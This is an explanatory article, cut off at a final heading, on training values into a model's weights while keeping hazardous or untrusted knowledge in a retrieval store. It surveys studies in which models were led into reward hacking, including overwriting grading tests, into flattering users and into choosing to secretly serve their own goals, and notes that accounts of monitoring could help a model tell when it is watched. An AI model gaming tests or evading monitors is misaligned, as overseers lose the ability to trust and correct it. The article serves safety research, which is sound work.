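# Keeping Values in a Model's Weights and Hazardous or Untrusted Knowledge in Retrievable Context

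## What does it mean to keep values in weights and knowledge in context?

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word that might follow the text so far. It draws on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The context is the text the model is given when it answers: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the surrounding software has added. A model can answer a question correctly because training left the answer in its weights or because someone put the answer in its context, and the two cases look the same to someone who sees only the output.

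Several lines of research suggest dividing the work between a model's weights and its context. Developers would train the model's values into its weights. Values here are its stable tendencies in choosing what to do, such as honesty or refusing to help with harm. Knowledge that is dangerous, or that comes from text the developer cannot vouch for, would stay in an outside database, and software would fetch it into the context when a task called for it and the user had permission. Whether this makes sense depends on how weights and context work, as a simple fact like the name of Peru's president can show.

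### A fact on its way into the weights

Suppose a developer wants a model to know that Martín Vizcarra became president of Peru in March 2018, and adds news articles about it to the training text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each word from the words before it. When it reaches "the president of Peru, Martín", it may at first give "Vizcarra" a very low probability. The training program measures the error, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves each weight a tiny distance that way:

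new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error for that weight

The learning rate is a small number that limits the size of each step. The program takes one step per batch of texts, so the step that includes the article on Peru also reflects recipes, court rulings and computer code. That step makes Vizcarra's name slightly more probable in that position and also shifts many other predictions, but it doesn't store the sentence about him anywhere.

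In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how models learn facts they could not have seen before. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars, into the continuing pretraining of OLMo, an open model, in versions with one billion and seven billion weights. After every step they measured the probability the model assigned to key phrases. It jumped just after each exposure, then fell as training moved on to other text. With ten exposures, a hundred steps apart, the small gains accumulated faster than they faded. The jump was largest for sentences the model had seen word for word, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for conclusions that required combining several sentences. These models are small by current standards, but larger ones also learn by gradient steps,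 and a fact that appears in only a few documents may well fade before it is retained.

Parametric knowledge ("parameter" is another word for weight) is what a model can state or use with nothing relevant in its context. Researchers measure it with closed-book tests, in which the model answers questions without an accompanying passage.

Developers then post-train the model on examples of well-followed instructions, people's preferences between answers, and refusals of harmful requests. Most of the deliberate work on values happens at this stage, which typically adjusts the same weights in the same way as earlier training. A model's tendency to decline a request for poison and its ability to name a president both come from small changes to shared weights, so values are not stored separately unless someone designs the model that way.

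### The same fact by way of the context

If the training text leaves out Vizcarra, the developer can still get the right answer by placing an article about him in the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. This doesn't change the weights, so the fact is no longer available to the model once the software clears the window. Knowledge supplied this way is in-context knowledge. An open-book test measures how well a model uses it by supplying a passage that contains the answer.

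Someone or something has to find the right article first. Willison, a software developer and blogger, describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a trick: find text relevant to the user's request by other means, such as a search, and add it to the prompt. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, whose system shows each step clearly. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network, the document encoder, turned every passage into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, and these lists formed the index. When a question came in, a second encoder turned it into a list of the same length. The system then multiplied the two lists position by position and added up the results. A high total marks a good match:

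probability of choosing a passage ∝ exp(passage list · question list)

In training, the system kept the five or ten passages with the highest totals. It joined each one to the question and gave the combined text to a language model with 400 million weights, which wrote the answer. Because different passages might suggest different answers, the system averaged the model's predictions, counting those from better-matched passages more heavily. Current products more often paste several passages into a single prompt, and many let the model run its own searches, but the text still reaches the model through the context.

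Lewis and colleagues then tested how the system handles facts that change. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", once with an index built from the 2016 Wikipedia and once with one built from the 2018 version. With the matching index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong year's index, the figures fell to 12% and 4%. They didn't retrain the model between the two runs, so replacing the index was enough to change its answer about Peru from Kuczynski to Vizcarra.

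Retrieval adds delay, lengthens the context, and requires storage for a large index, whereas knowledge compressed into weights is quick to use but needs retraining to revise (*Mixture-of-Memories*, 2026). Models also often ignore supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that they rely on their weights more often as the context grows longer. A model trained on 2016 news may still name Kuczynski as Peru's president even with the correct article in its context. This is a practical argument for leaving changeable facts out of the weights, which would then be less likely to contradict the retrieved article.

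### Deleting a document and deleting a memory

To remove Vizcarra from the retrieval system, an operator searches the index for the name and deletes the passages that contain it. There may be hundreds, and the operator may miss one, but can read every passage to confirm that the name is gone. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (2024) notes that when Europeans gained a right to have personal data forgotten, Google could comply in the same way, by dropping links from its search index, whereas erasing data from a trained network was hard enough to start its own research field.

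With weights there is nothing comparable to look up. The gradient steps that taught the name also adjusted weights that serve other purposes, and the effects spread. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) measured this spread using 1,320 short, mostly odd texts. One stated that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, models began to suggest vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. The researchers calculated a priming score by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, averaged over such unrelated prompts. Priming was strong when the keyword's probability before training was below about one in a thousand, and weak when the keyword was more likely. Two changes to the training procedure cut priming by 50 to 95% while the model still learned the text.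 The study did not test presidents, but an older model would assign a low probability to a newly elected leader's name, so after training the name could plausibly turn up in answers about other countries.

Deleting a learned fact means undoing many small changes to the weights without disrupting what else those weights do. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes the same entanglement for dangerous material, where attack techniques and ordinary computer science share weights. It is also hard to check whether the deletion worked. A model that no longer outputs "Vizcarra" may have lost the name, or it may only have stopped producing it in response to the questions the tester tried.

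### The proposal and its two motives

Under this proposal, developers remove hazardous and untrusted material from the training text. They pretrain and post-train the model on the rest, so that its weights hold language, general knowledge, reasoning and values. They put the removed material, or the useful part of it, in an external store. When a task needs this material, software checks who is asking and why, then adds the relevant documents to the model's context without changing its weights.

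Values go into the weights because they have to apply no matter what text the model receives. A developer can write rules into the context as a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, but other text in the same context window can override them.

Hazardous and untrusted knowledge stay out of the weights for different reasons, and they call for different treatment. Hazardous knowledge, such as a method for making a virus spread more easily, stays out so that nobody can misuse it. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that a model without the knowledge to make a bomb is of little help in making one, even if a user has fully jailbroken it (got around its safety training). Untrusted knowledge stays out so that it does not shape the model's values. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that extra training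 documents about misbehaving AI made models misbehave more.

Hazardous and untrusted text need different safeguards. A virology protocol from a good journal may be accurate and have no effect on a model's character, but it is dangerous if the wrong person reads the model's answer, so access to it must be restricted. A long thread of stories about AI systems deceiving their makers wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so anyone may retrieve it, as long as it is never used in training. To check whether these safeguards worked, developers can test whether the model can answer questions about the protocol without retrieving it, and observe its choices to see whether the stories influenced it.

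Filtering may also work better for removing knowledge than for shaping values. In *Deep Ignorance*, the research paper behind the blog post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text to prevent misuse and found that the resulting ignorance was durable. Studies that filtered out toxic text were less successful, and their models sometimes resisted attacks worse than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filters can catch precise facts because these come from a small share of documents, while propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm do not depend on precise knowledge and can emerge despite filtering.

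### Where the idea was stated

The misuse half of the proposal appears almost complete in a comment on the forum LessWrong. The comment replied to *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a research agenda posted on 5 December 2023 by Stephen Casper, who later co-led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. The agenda argued for models that lack capabilities their users do not need. The commenter, RogerDearnaley, distinguished factual knowledge, such as the blueprint of an atomic bomb, from other senses of "know". For the small fraction of facts too dangerous to leave freely available, RogerDearnaley thought filtering the training set was the best guarantee. If a model occasionally needed such a fact, the developer could "supply it via Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) when needed and authorized."

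Other knowledge is skill, and the comment offers no such remedy for it. The microbiology needed to grow a pathogen for a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon. Recognising deceit overlaps with practising it, and it is hard to see which documents one could remove to make a model worse at deceiving but not at detecting deceit. For dual-use skills, RogerDearnaley saw two options: a model with enough understanding and good enough values to judge the case, or closely authorised and monitored access to a tool that cannot judge. Skills therefore mostly stay in the weights, where the model's values govern their use, and retrieval supplies the facts.

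The same thread contains objections. Thomas Kwa observed that GPT-4's coding ability does not reduce to a list of facts. The user aog pointed out that a model might assemble dangerous knowledge from ordinary textbooks, none of which a filter would flag. RogerDearnaley's view on bad *behaviour* is also hard to reconcile with the second motive. In a separate reply, the commenter did not want such behaviour filtered out, preferring to label examples of it during pretraining so that the model would understand both good and bad conduct and could then be steered to the good.

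Other work includes parts of this design. O'Brien and colleagues mention in a footnote that providers could open databases of dual-use knowledge only to trusted users. Researchers concerned with copyright have trained models on legally low-risk text and put the rest in a separate datastore.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou et al., 2026) makes a broader case for treating values and knowledge separately. It defines alignment as making a model follow human intentions and values, which depends heavily on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be inappropriate elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by disguising harmful requests as lessons. Capability control sets hard limits on what a system can do, even under deliberate attack. The paper argues that developers should enforce these limits in the training data, the weights,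 and the software around the model, because each layer fails in a different way. It also distinguishes removing a capability from suppressing it, and reports that most methods applied after pretraining only suppress it.

Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a well-aligned model would need no further limits. They reply that attackers manipulate the context-sensitive judgement such a model relies on. The second is that knowledge is too interconnected to remove. They concede that perfect removal is difficult but argue that making attacks harder is still valuable, since most attackers have limited resources.

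Their argument supports keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights, but not the whole proposal. Their definition rules out detailed guidance on making a human pathogen deadlier in *any* context, so a database designed to supply it to approved virologists breaks the rule. Anyone who wants retrieval for authorised users has to either give up the absolute prohibition or limit the database to material the prohibition doesn't cover.

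### What has to be true

The proposal rests on four claims, each of which could fail while the others held.

1. **Training text shapes values.** If post-training fully determined how a model behaves, there would be little to gain from keeping untrusted text out of pretraining.
2. **Knowledge can move out of the weights without ruining ability.** A model has to know enough to recognise that it needs a document, to search for it, and to understand it on arrival. A chemist's handbook is not much use to someone who has never studied chemistry.
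3. **Developers can control access.** The store has to open for the right people and stay shut for others, and the material must not be a web search away.
4. **Text that a model only reads does not itself change its values.** The weights stay fixed during a conversation, but behaviour depends on weights and context together, so a retrieved document might still alter what the model does while it remains in the window.

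The misuse motive depends on the claims about ability and access, and would hold even if pretraining text had no influence on values. The motive for keeping untrusted text in context depends on training on a document affecting a model's values in a way that reading it does not, and access restrictions hardly matter. If reading a document swayed the model just as much, moving it from the training set to the database would only delay its effect until someone retrieved it.

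## Does what a model reads in training change its values?

A developer who keeps stories of scheming AI out of the training text assumes that a model can pick up a tendency from text that merely describes it. This isn't obvious, because a model can learn to predict the next word of a novel about a murderer without becoming more murderous, and post-training is later used to set its behavior. Researchers have tested the assumption by training models on statements about how some AI system behaves, then checking whether the models start to behave that way.

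### Acting on a description

What a model reads in training does change its values to a degree. A model can act on an instruction that appeared only in its training documents, even when nothing in the prompt repeats it. This is usually called out-of-context reasoning or out-of-context learning. In ordinary in-context learning, the model follows an instruction in the prompt, such as "answer in German".

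Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and wrote a one-sentence description of each. One chatbot, Pangolin, answered every question in German. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight model, on the descriptions alone, with no examples of German answers. Then they asked it in English how Pangolin would reply to an everyday question, and counted a reply in German as a pass.

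GPT-3 scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots after fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. After fine-tuning on 300 paraphrases of each description instead ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), it scored 17%. That is still a poor score, but copying can't explain it, because the descriptions contained no demonstrations. Larger models did better. Even the small ones could recite a description when asked, and their main weakness was in acting on it. Web text tends to repeat an idea in many wordings, so ordinary pretraining is closer to the paraphrased condition than to the identical copies.

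A further experiment by Berglund and colleagues matters more for values, because a description with a weak direct effect determined which behaviour later training reinforced. The experiment used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The prompt asked, in English, for a film review by Pangolin. A cheerful review earned up to one point, and writing it in German earned a ten-point bonus that the prompt did not mention. A model that had read about Pangolin was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. A control model, fine-tuned on the same documents minus those about Pangolin, never found the bonus. After this training, the first model tended to use German even when the prompt named other chatbots.

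*Tell, don't show* (2023) trained models on statements together with examples that contradicted them, and found that the statements still shifted what the models predicted. The effect grew with model size, though much less than most abilities do. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes two related results. Betley and colleagues trained models always to take the risky option, and the models then described themselves as risky. Training on conduct can therefore change how a model describes itself, just as training on descriptions can change its conduct. Treutlein and colleagues found that models could infer a fact by combining training examples, none of which was enough to establish it alone. This is a problem for any plan to keep material out of the weights, because a model may still infer a fact from remaining clues after every document that states it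 has been removed.

### Documents about reward hacking

In 2025 a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tried the same approach on reward hacking, which is closer to a value than answering in German is. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request, for instance by tampering with the test that grades a program. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used a Claude model to write two large sets of documents about an imaginary world. The first set describes Claude as always hacking its reward when it gets the chance. The second describes it as putting the user's intent above everything and never hacking. Neither set includes an example of Claude hacking its reward. Both use the vocabulary of reward hacking about equally often, so a difference between the models trained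 on them should come from what the documents claim about Claude.

The team trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other, using 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the first set and 92 million from the second. They then tested the models in three ways. In each test, they gave the models a scratchpad for reasoning and told them that nobody would check it.

- Office-style tasks came with a temptation. A model might have to write a persuasive phone review from a list of specifications, and another model judged whether it had exaggerated the features or played down known faults.
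- Political questions followed a short self-description by the user, such as a 37-year-old liberal politician, to see whether the model would tailor its answer.
- Programming puzzles came with the code that would grade them, including a flaw that let the model replace the test with one that always passed.

On the office tasks, the largest model in the main series hacked 4.7% of the time before training on the documents. Training on the first set raised the rate to 9.1%, while training on the second set instead lowered it to 3.5%. For Haiku, a separate model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. Two of the smaller models each followed this pattern in only one direction. The scratchpads changed more than the behaviour did. After training on the first set, explicit reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% in the largest model,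 and larger models showed larger increases.

The largest model hacked less after training on the well-meant documents, but they too raised its rate of reward-seeking reasoning, to 2.2%. This was apparently because some of them argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models a minimal round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, and ran all three tests. Pro-hacking documents increased flattery of the user's politics, and anti-hacking documents reduced it. Attempts to overwrite the programming test remained very rare, at 0.09% after the pro-hacking documents and 0.02% without them, but only the model trained on pro-hacking documents succeeded.

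Realistic post-training, using either supervised training on conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, removed most of these effects. Test overwriting fell to zero or within error of zero. The extra deception disappeared under every scheme except one, which left a small increase. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some too small to distinguish from chance. The benefit of the anti-hacking documents lasted through reinforcement learning but not through supervised training. A commercial developer would apply both kinds of post-training in sequence, which the researchers expect would shrink the effects further.

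One of their side experiments suggests that, as with Pangolin, the documents a model has read can affect what it learns from later training, even after their visible effects have faded. After supervised training, all the models showed little reward-seeking. The team then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded both hacks and honest solutions. All of them learned to hack more, but those that had read the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

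The researchers call these results preliminary. They added an unnaturally large amount of text on one theme to the end of pretraining, and the extra training also made the models somewhat less capable. The experiment shows that descriptions can change a tendency like this one, but not whether the AI stories normally found across the web do so.

### Pretraining on accounts of good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues took up that question by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varying only what the training text contained about AI. There were four mixes:

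- ordinary web text;
- the same text after a keyword filter had removed about 9% of the documents, among them most discussion of AI and stories of hostile machines;
- ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave badly, making up about 1% of the total;
- ordinary text plus a similar quantity of documents in which AI systems face the same choices and behave well.

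The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and passages of science fiction. In many of the documents about good conduct, the AI considers the bad option before rejecting it.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or secretly serve the current model's goals. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, so they could see whether any effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The last column of the table gives results on the main questions after post-training, with the model instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

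| Training text | Misaligned choices before post-training | The same, on held-out questions | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing bad ones did, and the effect extended to the held-out questions. With both the filter and the good examples, the models chose the misaligned option 4% of the time before post-training and 7% after it, so the filter added little beyond the good examples.

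The 45% for the model trained on ordinary text may reflect confusion as much as bad values. A model that guessed at random would pick the misaligned answer half the time. So would a model that always chose the first option, because the researchers presented each question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text was more biased towards one position than the other models were. The 51% in the third row is about what guessing would produce, so it isn't evidence that the model prefers to misbehave.

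Experiments that varied when the misaligned documents were added give better evidence that bad examples do harm. When Tice and colleagues added them only during the last tenth or so of pretraining, misaligned choices rose to 67%. When they added them in a short extra stage at the very end, the rate was 73.5%, and 68% on the held-out questions, which is too high to be the result of guessing. These models also stayed worse after post-training, at 42% and 43%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Yet the model trained on such documents from the start finished post-training at 21%, better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

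Good examples also worked when they were added late. Adding half a billion tokens of them in the short final stage reduced misaligned choices to about 1% before post-training and 9% after it. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating all of pretraining. The method lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

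It is harder to judge how far this effect extends beyond the test questions, because the synthetic documents closely resembled the main questions and even the held-out ones concerned the same family of dilemmas. Training on fiction instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well. The researchers suspect that this is because most of a novel's text is plot and scenery, or because a model this small can't apply a lesson from a story to a decision about its own successor. Good examples lowered scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism on personality questionnaires, but post-training removed most of the difference.

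More recent results from Anthropic, published in May 2026, give more support to training on stories. Documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave) and fiction about admirable AIs improved behaviour even though neither resembled the tests. In the same post, one intervention that used training material close to the test cut the measured rate of agentic misalignment (harmful actions by models working as agents) without improving results on a separate set of audits. Training of that kind leaves most of the problem in place and makes it harder to detect. A news report, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, quotes the company as attributing the original misbehaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." This is Anthropic's diagnosis of its own model, and the controlled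 evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that good documents help.

Post-training by itself can also substantially reduce misaligned answers. Tice and colleagues ran their questions on OLMo-2 7B, a public model of similar size from another developer. With the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned option 8% of the time, slightly less often than their own best unfiltered model, although its training didn't include their documents about virtuous AI. The two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the result shows that a model can score low on this test without special pretraining.

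Pretraining text seems to influence how a model interprets its later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) inserted a stage between pretraining and alignment training in which models read documents discussing their Model Spec, a description of the behaviour the developer intends. Two models that then went through identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which Spec they had read about. Examples of good behaviour are usually compatible with several principles, and the earlier reading helps determine which one the model learns.

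### What training on conduct can undo

Descriptions have limited influence on a model's values, most clearly when the model is later trained on bad conduct itself. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on stories of good AI recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Tice and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which the same effect appeared in realistic post-training.

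By contrast, when the team trained the models further on harmless data (729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code), each kept roughly the level of misalignment it had at the end of post-training. The effects of good early reading can therefore last through harmless training, though they don't make a model immune to harmful training.

This affects how much a developer gains by keeping untrusted *descriptions* out of the weights. A few thousand examples of a model giving bad advice, or a reinforcement learning task that rewards cheating, may damage a model's values more than a large collection of stories about robot uprisings. Retrieval can't prevent that damage, because it comes from rewards and demonstrations, and a model can't look those up later instead of being trained on them.

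### Does good behaviour require knowledge of bad?

Filtering may even backfire. If a developer removes every mention of reward hacking from the training text, the model is less likely to try it. But reinforcement learning tasks have flaws, and over millions of attempts the model may find a hack by chance and be rewarded for it. A model that had read about reward hacking could recognise what it had done and might correct itself. The filtered model has to infer from the reward how it is supposed to behave, and it may draw a worse conclusion. The filter would also have removed most of what people have written about which AI actions are good or bad, and why.

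Tice and colleagues don't recommend filtering out discussion of AI, because they judge that once good examples are present, the small benefit doesn't justify the effort or the risk of losing useful text. A model without knowledge of AI misalignment would also be a poor assistant to researchers studying it or officials seeking advice about it. Before post-training, the filtered model scored *higher* than the unfiltered one on psychopathy and other dark traits. The researchers think it had simply learned little about how an AI system ought to behave, which pushed its answers towards chance.

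They make an exception for some technical material. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. Such text won't help anybody build a weapon and probably doesn't corrupt a model's character, but it could weaken oversight. A safety researcher might still need the model to read it, so of all the writing about AI, it may be the best candidate for a retrievable store.

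Two experiments on toxic and harmful text give the argument from ignorance firmer support. Both teams wanted chatbots that produce less harmful output, and neither studied scheming or long-term goals.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on web text that they had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, after which nearly all of them refused. Differences between the models appeared only after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals even though the problems are harmless. The researchers then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

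A model pretrained on all the raw text complied with 38.8% of the harmful requests, while one pretrained only on the safest text (score 0) complied with 43.8%. The team's explanation is that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The safest subset was also narrower, so some of the five-point difference may be because that model was weaker overall.

Putting the harmful material back in a different form worked much better. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite mildly and moderately harmful pages with context and explanation. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why people did such things. With this text added, compliance fell to 33.6%. It fell to 25.1% when they added dialogues, based on the worst pages, in which an assistant declines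 a request and explains why. Adding essays that explain the ethics of the same cases lowered it to 20.0%.

The team also marked unsafe passages during pretraining with a special tag. When the finished model wrote an answer, the software compared possible continuations and threw out the half most likely to lead to that tag. Compliance fell to about 8%. Introducing the tag only during fine-tuning left compliance near 30%. Tagging is similar to RogerDearnaley's idea of labelling bad behaviour in the training text, and it lets the developer steer the model away from that behaviour.

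Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer an account of why such a handle might need bad data. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It has far more concepts than dimensions, so directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept by its closest neighbour:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

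Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to every other, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another. In a toy network that represented twelve patterns in four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in a cleaned training set, its direction may lie close to those of harmless concepts, in which case pushing the model away from toxicity will disturb those concepts too.

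They then tried this on language models with a billion weights. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. With 10% 4chan text, the model's average toxicity score on one standard set of prompts rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. The researchers next applied steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score only to 36, but lowered the 4chan model's to 16. The benefit shrank with more than 10% 4chan text, though steered models were still less toxic than the clean one.

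Other forms of post-training showed the same pattern less strongly. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left the clean model at 39 and the 4chan model at 27. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers left the two almost level, at 39 and 38. Under strong steering, the 4chan model was almost free of toxicity, scoring below 3, but its general ability to predict text declined more than the clean model's.

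A developer has to know which behaviour to steer away from and be able to recognise it. Toxic sentences are usually easy to recognise, but a deceptive sentence may look exactly like an honest one. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result extends from toxicity to other traits, so it isn't safe to assume that 10% of documents about treacherous AI would make treachery easier to remove. The experiments by Tice and colleagues give one hint that it might. Their model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining came out of post-training better than the ordinary model, and they suggest that this may be the same effect. But their models trained on such documents late show that this exposure can easily make the outcome worse.

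### Facts and propensities

These findings suggest that removing harmful text makes a model less safe, which seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' results. Removing virology from the training data made their models safer, and the models stayed ignorant of it even when attackers tried to retrain them. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of the models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered versions weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and attackers could break them by filling the prompt with examples of bad answers.

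O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filters can catch precise facts but not propensities, which would explain the difference. A model that has never read about explosives may still confidently make up a bomb recipe when asked for one. Its willingness to try comes from general habits, such as continuing in the style of the prompt or giving people what they ask for, which it learns from every kind of text.

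This fits most of the evidence, though the line between facts and propensities is less sharp than the hypothesis suggests. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, filtering out talk of AI did shift a propensity, from 45% to 31% before post-training and from 34% to 28% after. How an AI assistant behaves may be an intermediate case. It is a propensity, but a model learns much of what an AI assistant is from a recognisable body of writing, which a filter can identify. As for facts, models were able to infer some that no single document stated, which suggests that a filter works best on details too specific to guess.

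The proposal can rely on removal for hazardous knowledge, but not for all untrusted text about bad conduct. Moving all of that text to an outside store would deprive the model of material that teaches it to recognise such conduct, and would help less than adding good examples. The experiments support keeping much of the text in training, with explanations or labels attached, but leaving raw accounts of misbehaving AI out of the final stretch of pretraining, where they did the most lasting harm.

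## Can a model be trained to look facts up instead of memorising them?

An ordinary retrieval system adds documents to a model that may already have memorised much of what they contain. This isn't enough for hazardous facts, because a user could still get them out of the model without the database. Several research teams have trained models from the start to depend on an outside store of facts. They wanted to reduce legal risk, make facts easier to correct, or make small models more accurate, and none of them tested dangerous knowledge.

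### Keeping copyrighted text in a datastore

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to use copyrighted and private text without training on it. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens of text that carried little legal risk, because it was in the public domain or its licence allowed almost any use. Code and legal documents made up 86% of this text. They put riskier material, such as news, recent books, private emails and clinical notes, in a datastore that the model used only when answering.

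They tried two ways of using the store. The first was a simple form of RAG that retrieves one block of text at a time. The second, nearest-neighbour language modelling, changes the model's predictions directly, without adding anything to the context.

To build the second kind of store, the researchers ran the model over the stored text and saved an entry for every token. Each entry pairs the token with a list of numbers that the model computed from the words leading up to it. When the model later writes something, software computes the same kind of list for the text so far and finds the closest entries. Their tokens become candidates for the next word, with closer entries counting for more. The system then mixes the store's probability for each word with the model's own:

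p = λ · p_store + (1 − λ) · p_model

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the store's share. (Min and colleagues use λ for the model's share instead, which makes no difference to the method.)

In one of their examples, a passage from a Harry Potter novel describes a mass breakout and the next word is "Azkaban", the name of the wizards' prison. The closest stored entry comes from an earlier novel, where a character recalls being sent there. Suppose λ is 0.3, the store gives "Azkaban" a probability of 0.9, and the model by itself gives it 0.02:

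0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.284

If an operator deletes every entry that leads to "Azkaban", the model's weights don't change, but p_store for that word drops to zero and the total falls to 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. This is less than the model's own 0.02 because the store still accounts for 30% of the result, all of which now goes to other words.

Min and colleagues tested this kind of deletion on all seven Harry Potter novels. They measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The model alone averaged 17.4 on the novels. With a store that included the other six books but never the one being tested, it averaged 12.9. When all the Harry Potter books were removed from the store, perplexity rose to 16.5, and most of the benefit was lost.

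### How much the datastore made up for

To see how much the restricted training had hurt performance, the researchers compared their model with Pythia, a model of about the same size trained mostly on legally risky text. They tested both on eight kinds of text that the restricted training data covered poorly or only in part. The table shows the average perplexity across all eight and the results for four of them. Lower perplexity is better.

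| Test text | Model alone | Stored text in context | Nearest neighbours | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books, mostly copyrighted | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |

On average, nearest-neighbour retrieval closed 91% of the gap to Pythia, while placing text in the context closed 27%. The 91% average is high in large part because the model with a store did better than Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes. On books, the store closed only 28% of the gap. Min and colleagues also built a separate store for each kind of text from the same source as the test data, and a real system would seldom have such well-matched material.

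The lower figure matters more for the proposal to keep hazardous knowledge in context, which depends on the model reading what it retrieves. Min and colleagues traced most of the remaining gap to the model's own predictions, which were poor on unfamiliar kinds of text. The lists of numbers used for matching were much less affected. A retrieved news article helps less if the model has mainly learned to predict code and court rulings. But this model was small and had no training in using retrieved passages, so the 27% probably understates what a current model could do.

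Both methods also slowed the model considerably, and nearest-neighbour search was usually the slower of the two. As the researchers enlarged the store, accuracy kept improving, but the delay also grew.

### Removing facts from inside a sentence

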